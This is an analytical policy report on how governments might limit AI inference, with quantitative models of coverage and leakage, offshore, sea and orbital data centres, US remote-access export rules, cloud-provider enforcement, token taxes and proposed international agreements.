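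Ten million home computers, each with a tenth of an H100's speed, would equal a million H100s, or about 6 per cent of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. In practice their output would be lower, because owners switch them off and the machines are hard to coordinate. They could make up for little of a large cut in agent work, but they could do much more to undermine a policy aimed at routine office tasks, or an emergency order to stop a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

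### Net reduction

With its terms written out, the earlier formula for the overall, or net, reduction is

net reduction = coverage × cut × (1 − leakage)

As an illustration, take coverage of 46 per cent, a cut of one half and leakage of 60 per cent:

0.46 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.092, or 9.2 per cent

The 46 per cent is the share of the world's operating AI compute at sites that public researchers have mapped. No single government has authority over all of those sites, and a government could find others that the researchers missed. The leakage figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured leakage from a limit on inference.

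| Coverage | Cut | Leakage | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 50% | 60% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 6.0% |
| 79% | 50% | 60% | 15.8% |
| 46% | 25% | 60% | 4.6% |
| 46% | 80% | 60% | 14.7% |
| 46% | 50% | 0% | 23.0% |
| 46% | 50% | 90% | 2.3% |

The coverage figures of 30 and 79 per cent are the ends of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval. Of the terms, leakage makes the largest difference here and has the least evidence behind it.

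Changing one term at a time is somewhat misleading, because the terms affect one another. A deeper cut makes tokens scarcer and gives companies more reason to reroute, while wider coverage leaves less capacity to reroute to. For leakage to reach 60 per cent in the illustration, data centres outside the limit would have to raise output by about 26 per cent. If they could raise it by only 10 per cent, leakage would be at most 23 per cent and the net reduction at least 17.6 per cent.

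If the other data centres use all their spare capacity to replace what the limit removed, the net reduction is

*c* × *t* − *s* × (1 − *c*)

or zero if that is negative. With a cut of one half and spare capacity of a quarter, coverage of 46 per cent gives a net reduction of 9.5 per cent, and coverage of 72 per cent gives 29 per cent. Coverage rises by a little more than half, but the effect triples.

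On the same assumptions, a limit that covers one-third or less of the world's AI compute does not reduce inference. The United States is the only country with more than a third of that compute on its territory. Other countries acting alone could still reduce inference somewhat, because laws, contracts and delays would keep some of the work from moving. The reduction would shrink over time if companies built new capacity abroad.

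## Offshore facilities

An offshore facility is any data centre outside the territory of the state that wants to limit inference, whether on foreign soil, at sea or in orbit. Almost all offshore AI compute today is on foreign soil. Companies can reroute requests to chips already running abroad, and if a limit lasts for years, they can also build new data centres where it doesn't apply. Leakage then depends on how quickly other states offer land, electricity and permits, and on whether anyone can stop chips from reaching those states.

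### Why companies build abroad

Cheap electricity has a limited effect on a data centre's costs, because the chips cost more than the power they use. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a review from the University of Virginia, puts computing hardware at 57 to 72 per cent of the cost of a data centre on land, and electricity at 7 to 13 per cent of its operating costs. It prices an H100 at $27,000 to $40,000. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the whole-site figure used earlier, an H100 uses about 61,000 kilowatt-hours in five years. That electricity costs roughly $3,700 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and $13,500 at 22 cents, the range for American industrial users in 2025.

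Waiting for a grid connection can cost a company more than buying expensive electricity. If the company spreads the price of an H100 chip over five years, it loses $5,400 to $8,000 for every year the chip sits idle, so it may well choose expensive power now over cheap power in two years. A throttle that leaves chips idle causes the same loss. The owner of 50,000 idle H100s would lose $270 million to $400 million a year, and could spend a good part of that on moving them abroad and still save money.

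Some companies also want to be near their users. OpenAI has said that its project in Abu Dhabi could serve up to half the world's population within 2,000 miles, a distance that adds about 32 milliseconds to the round trip. Chinese companies mainly want access to the best chips, which American rules stop them from buying for use at home.

Host states get construction work, tax revenue and a large customer for their electricity companies. Many also want more control over the computing their citizens depend on, and Richardson and colleagues cite India's data-centre policy as an example. But 537 of the 775 projects in their dataset involved another country's government or companies, so most hosts share that control with a foreign partner. A finished data centre also employs few people and competes with households for power and water.

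### Malaysia

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, owes much of its data-centre boom to its neighbour. When Singapore stopped approving new sites in 2019, developers found cheaper land and electricity in Johor, which a short cable could connect to Singapore. Malaysia also offered tax relief and faster grid connections. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Totals like these usually include unbuilt projects.

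By mid-2025 Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had agreed to supply data centres with about 6 gigawatts, but those already running drew only about a tenth of that. If all 6 gigawatts went to AI, they would power about 4 million H100s, a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Johor has also become more selective. In 2024 a state committee rejected about 30 per cent of data centre applications, partly to protect water and electricity supplies.

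The owners of Johor's data centres come from several countries. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, is developing a 500-megawatt park in Kulai. AirTrunk, an Australian company, belongs to the American investor Blackstone, and DayOne, based in Singapore, began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. Their tenants include American cloud providers and Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. No single foreign government could therefore reach most of Johor's compute through its own operators.

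### The United Arab Emirates

Companies close to the state lead data-centre construction in the Emirates. G42, an AI group whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is developing the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The partners planned to open 200 megawatts of it in 2026, enough to power about 140,000 H100s. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, also builds capacity for Microsoft. The Federation of American Scientists describes Khazna as the largest data-centre construction firm in the Middle East and North Africa.

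Both G42, an Emirati AI company, and the American companies operating in the Emirates need US permission to import advanced American chips. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for the American companies. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

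The United States secured influence over the compute at Stargate UAE before most of the chips arrived. If Congress limited inference by American companies worldwide, the site would be among the easiest foreign ones to include, because American companies are to run it and G42 wants more chips. A European government would not have this leverage, even though Abu Dhabi is close enough to serve its citizens. The Emirates could refuse to enforce a foreign limit on their own soil, but doing so would put their chip supply at some risk.

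### Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres

Chinese AI companies are the main test of whether a state can apply its rules to compute abroad. For the first four years of its controls on chip sales to China, the United States did little to stop Chinese companies from using the same chips outside China. They could rent chips from a foreign operator or have a foreign subsidiary buy them.

Renting was generally lawful. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers, because the data would have taken too long to send. Inference is much easier to place abroad because questions and answers contain little data. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips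 for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor.

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system, which left sellers unsure whether the older requirement still applied. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that chip orders to Southeast Asia surged over the following year, though nobody knows how many went to Chinese subsidiaries. According to Quartz (2026), the chips included Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

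On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 licence requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. But it told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they already had, "until further notice". The guidance therefore restricted future purchases but not existing inference, and it did not mention renting.

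### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security next restricted the renting of advanced chips, in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule is the closest any government has come to limiting inference in other countries' data centres, because its stated purpose covers the "training or running" of advanced models. Shops and social networks may still rent chips for recommender systems, which the bureau considers less dangerous.

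The threshold is quite low. American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At its 8-bit speed, an H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The rule applies above 12 million TPP, or

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Such a cluster needs about one megawatt. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that an operator runs as a single system count together, so two linked sites that each rented 400 H100s to Chinese companies would need a licence.

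The rule's control over chips already abroad is its boldest and least certain part. If an operator in Johor bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a large Chinese customer, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is that they won't be able to buy the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

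Washington has also put pressure on host governments. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The same rule includes the licence requirement, described earlier, for chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries. That requirement exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption favours American operators in the five countries, which would over time give Washington authority over more of the compute there.

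Malaysia complied quickly. Its trade minister said on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that operators should follow it. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that days later the government advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on an American blacklist. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) describes the same step as an order from the investment agency. An order gives an operator a better excuse for breaking a contract than advice does. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that Malaysia was also considering a law to let officials monitor data centres and their use of chips. Such a law would give Malaysia the register it would need if it wanted to limit inference itself.

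There are early signs that the rule is having an effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia has warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) predicts trouble for Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand, in an industry that already faced questions about its financing. The effect will be clearer after February, when operators have to show a licence or drop the customer.

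Even if every operator obeys, total inference may not fall, because operators can rent the freed chips to other customers. The rule also depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on who developed the model. A Malaysian company that runs a Chinese open-weight model for its own customers would seem to fall outside the rule, unless it were in fact providing the computing for a Chinese company. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run inference abroad, which would make this distinction more important.

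### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule relies on the government's power over chips because American export law does not explicitly mention using them remotely. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the Senate for this reason, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. The House version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would allow controls on remote use only if the Secretary of Commerce decided that it could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

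The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records no progress since. In July, senators were preparing to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but this was not one of them (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A milder proposal from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspicious customers voluntarily (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

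The act would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and could support much broader rules. But its test of serious risk would make it hard to use to protect office jobs. A president who thought a particular model was dangerous could probably meet the test.

### Data embassies

Some host states have instead agreed to let another state's law govern a facility on their soil, known as a data embassy. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, because it wanted copies of its most important government records to survive an invasion or a cyberattack. The agreement makes Estonia's rooms in a Luxembourg data centre inviolable, so local officials can't seize the equipment, or enter without Estonia's consent. Estonia uses the rooms to store databases, not to run AI for the public.

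Bahrain extended the idea to private customers. Its Legislative Decree 56 of 2018 places a foreign customer's data in a Bahraini data centre under the law and courts of the customer's home state. Saudi Arabia went further in a draft Global AI Hub Law that it published for comment in April 2025. The draft has three kinds of hub:

- a private hub, which a foreign government uses alone and which has privileges like an embassy's
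- an extended hub, where a company operates under a foreign state's law by agreement between the two governments
- a virtual hub, where a Saudi provider hosts foreign customers' content under the law of a state that Saudi Arabia has designated

These texts mainly protect data and premises, and their drafters don't seem to have considered limits on computing. A virtual hub under German law would probably have to follow German rules on personal data, but a German cap on the number of running chips might not apply, since the chips belong to a Saudi provider. An extended hub is more promising for a government that wants to limit inference, because the foreign law could cover the operator's conduct.

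The same arrangement could also shelter compute from a limit. If Saudi Arabia limited inference and the guest state did not, an operator could argue that the Saudi limit did not apply inside its hub. Saudi Arabia would still control the power lines outside, but cutting them would probably breach the agreement. Whether data embassies raise or lower coverage therefore depends on which of the two governments wants the limit.

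### Data centres at sea

A few small data centres already operate in or on the water, mainly because seawater cools them cheaply. The Chinese company Highlander runs one on the seabed off Hainan, and in February 2025 it added a module with more than 400 servers. The company says the module can handle 7,000 conversations a second with a DeepSeek model, so some inference takes place at sea. In October 2025 builders finished the first phase of another off Shanghai, with 2.3 megawatts of a planned 24. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed near Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and found they failed less often than servers on land, but it did not continue the project. In the United States, Nautilus opened a 7-megawatt data centre on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, in 2021.

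Larger offshore data centres are still only planned. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and its partner Kinetics want to convert a ship into a data centre of 20 to 73 megawatts and start operating it in 2027. Even at 73 megawatts, it would have about half the capacity of a single building at OpenAI's site in Abilene.

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over the water up to 12 nautical miles from shore, and the working facilities described above are all in port or close to the coast. Between 12 and 200 nautical miles, the state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations built for economic purposes, which would very likely include a data centre fixed to the seabed. Outside territorial waters, however, a ship's flag state keeps the main authority over it. Lawyers could disagree about whether a barge moored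 in one place for ten years is a ship or an installation.

Beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, only a ship's flag state (the country where it is registered) can normally regulate it. An owner could choose a country that has no interest in limiting AI. But the ship would still need chips, fuel, spare parts and a fast connection to the shore, and other states could stop their companies from supplying these. HavenCo, which opened a data centre in 2000 on a wartime fort off the English coast, offered customers freedom from most countries' laws, though Britain regards the fort as lying within its territorial waters. HavenCo also depended on outside companies for its internet connection. It never attracted many customers and closed in 2008.

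### Data centres in orbit

Satellites in the right orbit get nearly constant sunlight and need neither land nor a grid connection, but the working systems are very small. Starcloud, an American company, launched a test satellite in November 2025 with one H100, which ran a small Google language model. China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Their reported combined speed is 5 quadrillion operations per second, equal to about two and a half H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit numbers. The two systems together are slower than one ordinary server with eight H100s.

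The planned constellations are far larger. China intends to expand its constellation to about 2,800 satellites. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has applied to launch up to one million satellites for orbital computing. The US communications regulator accepted the application for review in February 2026, five days after SpaceX filed it. NSDPI lists Google, Blue Origin and several other companies as exploring similar ideas.

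Cost is the main obstacle to orbital data centres. NSDPI uses a model by the engineer Andrew McCalip that puts the five-year cost of one gigawatt, excluding chips, at $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on land. Even if launching a kilogram cost $1 instead of the assumed $1,600, the orbital version would still cost $58.9 billion. Orbit becomes slightly cheaper than land, at $15.4 billion, only if launch costs fall to $30 a kilogram and the satellites also become much lighter, cheaper and more durable. The model's satellites generate 27 kilowatts each, so a gigawatt would take about 37,000 of them in constant sunlight. The model also leaves out maintenance and insurance, which would widen the cost gap.

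Operators can escape national jurisdiction less easily in orbit than on the high seas. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Only a state that took part in the launch or hosted it may register the satellite, so its owner has less choice of where to register than a shipowner does. The United States could order SpaceX to switch off its chips in orbit, just as it could those in Memphis, but it could not send an inspector to check that the company had complied.

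Other governments would have to act through licensing on their own territory. Each country licenses the radio frequencies and the ground stations or terminals that satellites need to exchange data with users there. According to NSDPI, China has built partnerships and ground stations across Africa and South America, which gives the host countries some influence over Chinese satellites. NSDPI predicts that orbital data centres will handle training and other batch work first, because links through space are slower than fibre for many purposes. If so, these data centres will matter less for chatbots than for overnight agent work that tolerates delay.

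| Facility | Status | Scale | State with main authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hainan, seabed | Working | More than 400 servers in the 2025 module | China, as coastal state |
| Shanghai, seabed | First phase built | 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW | China, as coastal state |
| Converted ship | Planned for 2027 | 20–73 MW | Flag state, or coastal state in its waters |
| Starcloud test satellite | Launched in November 2025 | One H100 | United States, as state of registry |
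| Three-Body constellation | 12 of about 2,800 satellites launched in May 2025 | About 2.5 H100s | China, as state of registry |
| SpaceX constellation | Applied for in 2026 | Up to one million satellites | United States, as state of registry |

### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the best precedent for a large country closing data centres whose work could continue elsewhere. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power from the locations of machines that connect to mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their rewards. By its estimates, China's share fell from about 75 per cent in 2019 to 44 per cent in May 2021 and to zero by July 2021.

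Other countries' shares rose at once, largely because Chinese mining had fallen. The American share rose from 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 per cent. Removing China's 46 per cent from the April total would alone have raised the American share to 31 per cent. Relocation took longer. The network's total speed had roughly halved by early July and returned to its former level around the end of the year, so leakage had reached about 100 per cent in little more than six months. In January 2022 the United States had 38 per cent of the restored total, which means American mining had more than doubled since April.

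Some of the recovery happened inside China. Cambridge's figures show China's share back at 22 per cent in September 2021 and at 21 per cent the following January. Cambridge's researchers thought many miners had never stopped and the location data had temporarily missed them. In late 2025 Reuters reported an estimate of 14 per cent from the data company Hashrate Index. China's government could not find all of these machines, even though it had full legal authority over them.

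Host countries did not welcome the miners indefinitely. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity in the autumn of 2021 and cut miners off from the grid in January 2022, when its share of global mining had already fallen to 13 per cent. A country that takes in AI data centres could also run short and cut them off, although AI companies earn more from each megawatt than miners do and can pay more for electricity.

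A limit on AI inference might be more effective than China's ban on Bitcoin mining appears to have been, because Bitcoin automatically compensates for lost machines. About every two weeks, its software adjusts the difficulty of mining so that the network produces one block of transactions roughly every ten minutes. When the Chinese machines went offline, the difficulty fell by 28 per cent in a single adjustment, and the remaining miners earned the coins that Chinese miners would have earned. AI has no similar mechanism that makes the remaining chips produce more tokens when others stop.

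AI hardware is harder to move than cryptocurrency mining machines. A miner could pack its machines into a shipping container and run them in a shed with fans and cheap power. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and a building for thousands of such racks usually takes at least a year to construct. Anyone could buy mining machines, many of them Chinese, without an American licence. Electricity was a miner's largest running cost, so miners largely chose locations for cheap power, whereas an AI company also has to consider chip licences and its customers.

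Having customers makes an AI company easier to trace than a Bitcoin miner, but also quicker to relocate. A miner's only customer is the Bitcoin network, which pays the same in Texas as in Sichuan and requires no contract. An AI company has invoices, data-protection duties and a reputation, so a government can put pressure on it or on the firms that buy from it. But miners had to ship their hardware when they relocated, because idle machines earn nothing and they kept almost none elsewhere to take over the work. An AI company can reroute requests within minutes if another region has spare capacity.

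Under a limit on AI, work would therefore probably move abroad sooner than it did under China's ban, first filling the spare capacity there and then moving more slowly while companies built new sites. The United States could slow that second stage further by refusing licences to export the idle chips. It currently requires no such licence for exports to most of its allies, and it exempts American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries named in the November rule.

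## Limits on providers, on sales, and by agreement between states

A company can avoid a limit on one building by moving the work to another. This is harder if the limit applies to the company, to each sale, or in every country that has many chips. Governments could use any of these approaches without first finding every data centre, though each requires different information.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

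Heim and colleagues propose giving cloud companies legal duties like those of banks and airlines. An airline keeps records on its passengers, checks their identities and refuses to let some of them board. A cloud company would have four roles:

- securer: protect customers' models and data from theft
- record keeper: keep figures on each customer's use of compute
- verifier: check who the customers are and whether their workloads follow the rules
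- enforcer: restrict or cut off customers who break the rules

A cloud company acting as an enforcer might refuse to run an unlicensed model, or disable one that was spreading between computers like a worm. Heim and colleagues were concerned with dangerous models, so the enforcement they describe targets particular customers. To limit inference in general, a provider would have to ration capacity among customers who had done nothing wrong, and someone would have to decide which customers got priority.

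Enforcement through cloud companies is practical because a few of them own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An order covering all their chips, at home and abroad, would reach about as much compute as one covering every data centre in the United States, and officials would deal with only five companies. All five have their headquarters in the United States, so no other government has the same authority over them.

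Suppose the five companies halved their inference and all other owners could supply a quarter more than they do now. The world's inference would then fall by at least

0.71 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.29 = 0.28, or 28 per cent

A law that named only these five would be easy to avoid, because a tenant could move from Amazon to CoreWeave without leaving the country. A law that applied to every owner above a certain size would prevent this. It would also have to cover chips that a company uses for its own models, as Heim and colleagues recommend, although no independent provider could check those chips.

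### Controls that providers already have

Ansari lists twenty controls on inference: six for monitoring it, seven for verifying the results and seven for enforcing rules. Fifteen rest on technology that at least one large provider already uses commercially. Two more are two to three years away, two need roughly five to ten years of research, and one is only an idea. These ratings are Ansari's own judgements. A second rater assessed seven of the controls, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two.

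Rate limits are probably the most useful of the fifteen for reducing inference. Providers already cap how much each customer can use per minute. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens, while its highest allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. A provider can change these limits in software, so a lower one could take effect within hours.

However, halving every customer's rate limit would not halve inference. A company that may use 10 million tokens a minute but averages 2 million would reach the new limit of 5 million only at its busiest moments, and it could open an account with a second provider. To cut inference predictably, a government would have to limit the total number of tokens each provider sells. Each provider would then have a reason to sell a larger share of its tokens from its largest and most expensive model, so the amount of office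 work done by AI might fall by less than the number of tokens.

Providers can also suspend a customer, usually in response to misuse, or withdraw a model within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable in June. Closing data centres could not cut off access worldwide as quickly.

Rate limits also have the advantage of being outside the model. A customer can retrain an open-weight model to remove its built-in refusals, but retraining can't remove a limit that the cloud company applies to the account.

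Ansari rates none of the controls adequate against a state that runs models on its own servers, three partly effective and seventeen inadequate. Rate limits are among the three because, Ansari argues, even such a state needs commercial platforms to reach customers on a large scale. That rating seems generous, since a state with enough chips could serve its own population without Amazon or Google.

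### Where the spare chips would go

A company that loses half its electricity will probably cut its research before it turns customers away. A limit on the tokens it sells instead frees compute for research. If a company that divides its compute evenly between customers and research has to halve its sales, a quarter of its chips become free, and it can increase its research compute by 50 per cent. A government that limits sales to protect jobs would reduce the number of tokens sold now, but might lead to a more capable model sooner, although the company would also have less revenue to pay for research.

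The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends nearly the reverse of an inference limit. The group, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, wants to slow the development of more capable models. One of its options would require American companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. A company that now uses half its compute for customers would have to raise that share from 50 to 70 per cent, an increase of two-fifths. Auditors with wide access inside each company would check that the claimed customer inference was real. The same auditors could enforce a maximum on customer inference instead of a minimum.

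A government that wants both fewer tokens and slower research therefore needs two limits. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends combining a cap and a tax on research compute, a separate cap on individual training runs, and a tax on the use of powerful models.

### A tax on tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed case for a token tax, a surcharge that a company pays on the tokens it sells. At 10 per cent, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. They mainly want to replace lost taxes on wages and share the gains from AI, so any fall in inference is a side effect.

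The tax depends on where the customer is. If a user in Greece buys tokens from an American company that runs its model in Malaysia, Greece collects the tax, and it still does if the company moves the work to Norway. A country with no AI chips can therefore impose the tax. The chips that Greek customers stop using may serve someone in Brazil instead, so world inference may hardly fall. That doesn't matter if the purpose is to protect Greek jobs, because Greek employers still pay the higher price.

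The seller knows exactly how many tokens it produced, but the tax authority doesn't. A dishonest company could under-report them by dividing the same text into tokens differently, or by leaving out the hidden tokens a model uses to reason. Irwin and colleagues propose an audit in three stages, with the cloud company as the auditor:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
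2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model, with separate rates for different languages.
3. If that fails too, the seller must show outside auditors how its model generated the text.

They admit that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so for now every audit would have to go to the third. Companies would resist that because it could expose trade secrets. Languages need separate rates because the same sentence takes more tokens in some than in others.

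How far a tax would reduce inference depends on how customers respond to prices. If customers bear the whole tax and demand has a constant price elasticity *e*, a tax at rate *r* leaves this fraction of the original demand:

1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵉ

If the price elasticity of demand is 1, a 10 per cent tax reduces demand by 9 per cent, and a 100 per cent tax halves it. Halving demand would take a 300 per cent tax if the elasticity were 0.5, and a 41 per cent tax if it were 2. Irwin and colleagues leave how strongly demand responds to price as a question for research. The tax rate would also have to keep rising, because Zhu found that the price for a given model quality roughly halves each year. A 100 per cent tax would therefore only return customers to the prices of a year earlier.

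During a chip shortage, a worldwide tax might not reduce inference at first. If customers want more tokens than the chips can produce, sellers can keep every chip busy by accepting a lower profit. Inference would fall later if lower profits led companies to build fewer data centres.

### Who would escape the tax

The proposed tax applies only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another is exempt. On a plain reading, a bank that buys tokens to replace its call centre would pay no tax. But Irwin and colleagues describe companies that run their own models to avoid the tax as evaders, so they may intend to tax some business use. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it covers much of the use that displaces workers. A government that wanted to slow automation would have to tax business use explicitly.

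When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, there is no seller to tax. At the prices given earlier, the chips and electricity for a server with eight H100s cost roughly $49,000 to $85,000 a year over five years, before staff and other equipment. If a firm spends $60,000 a year on tokens, a 100 per cent tax would raise its bill to $120,000 for the same use, so the server would be cheaper if an open-weight model were good enough. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced GPUs to find such firms, which brings back part of the problem of locating hardware.

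Foreign sellers are easier to reach than self-hosted models. The EU already requires foreign companies to pay value added tax on digital services they sell to European consumers. Business accounts are harder, because a multinational could sign its contract in Singapore and let employees in Athens use the account. The tax authority would need records of who paid and where people used the service.

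The home countries of the AI companies may also object. The United States threatened tariffs against countries with digital services taxes, which fall mainly on American technology companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going. Irwin and colleagues think that a group of countries acting together, such as the EU, could resist this pressure better than a single country.

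### Taxing operations instead

A government could tax data centres on the operations their chips perform. Irwin and colleagues accept that this may be easier to audit than a tax on tokens. An operator can't hide operations by counting tokens differently, and the tax would cover open-weight models on any cluster the government knew about.

Their main objection is that operations are a poor measure of the work AI does. Suppose a company improves its model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations. The text replaces just as much human work, but the tax on operations falls by half. They say the token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they define their tax as a percentage of the price, so it also falls if cheaper computation leads to cheaper tokens.

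Location is a bigger weakness for a government trying to limit inference. A tax on operations applies where the chips are, so a company can avoid it by sending requests abroad, just as it can avoid a throttle. The government could add a charge on imported inference, as the EU does for the carbon emissions behind imported steel, but it would have to rely on foreign operators' figures. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes. The tax on operations would then cover self-hosted models at home, and the token tax would cover purchases from abroad.

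### The dispute over slowing automation

Irwin and colleagues base their case partly on "Engel's Pause", the period from about 1790 to 1830 when British wages stagnated while output per worker grew quickly. New jobs eventually appeared, but many people were poorer for decades. A tax could slow the change and pay for support in the meantime.

One objection is that a tax would make AI companies innovate less and move elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues accept that high taxes have had this effect on innovative firms, and suggest exempting small companies and phasing the tax in. Another objection draws on the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led people to use more coal. Cheaper AI would similarly spread through the economy and raise productivity, and a tax would delay those gains. Irwin and colleagues reply that the tax could wait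 until AI was clearly transforming the economy, but by then many of the workers it was meant to protect might already have lost their jobs.

felipecalerof doesn't oppose slowing AI in some circumstances but thinks a flat token tax is badly aimed. It raises the price of tools that help a nurse as much as that of systems that replace her, and it treats weak models like powerful ones. A tax that applied only to more capable models would be closer to the harm, although someone would have to measure capability and companies would try to score low.

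According to the same post, a tax suits harm that grows gradually, such as unemployment, because it lets the most valuable uses continue and makes the cost to industry fairly predictable. A cap is better for harm that appears suddenly beyond some level, because it fixes the quantity. By that reasoning, a token tax is a reasonable way to protect jobs but a poor way to contain a dangerous model.

### Agreements between states

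Of the proposed international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, the four with numerical limits differ a good deal in strictness and in how they would check compliance:

| Proposal | Training banned above (operations) | Limits on speed | On-site inspectors | Kill switches | Search for hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ | None | Yes | No | No |
| Scher | 10²⁴ | Monitoring from 16 H100s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
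| Miotti | 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁷ a second, ban above 10¹⁹ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁸ a second, ban above 10²⁰ | No | Yes | No |

Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human that limits should be hard and unambiguous, so that each country can be sure its rivals are obeying. His limit applies to each system separately, so an agreement to reduce inference would instead need a limit on each country's total.

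The amount of AI compute each country owns is the simplest total to verify. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors would need only declarations of ownership and a way to confirm there were no large undeclared clusters. They would not have to know what any chip was doing. A limit on customer inference would be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to distinguish that inference from research at every large site.

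*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shutting off all AI compute could be very costly, and looks for ways to stop large training runs while other work continues. Such an agreement would not restrict most inference. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop both the development and the use of frontier AI worldwide. Governments could build it before agreeing to use it, which would make a later halt much faster.

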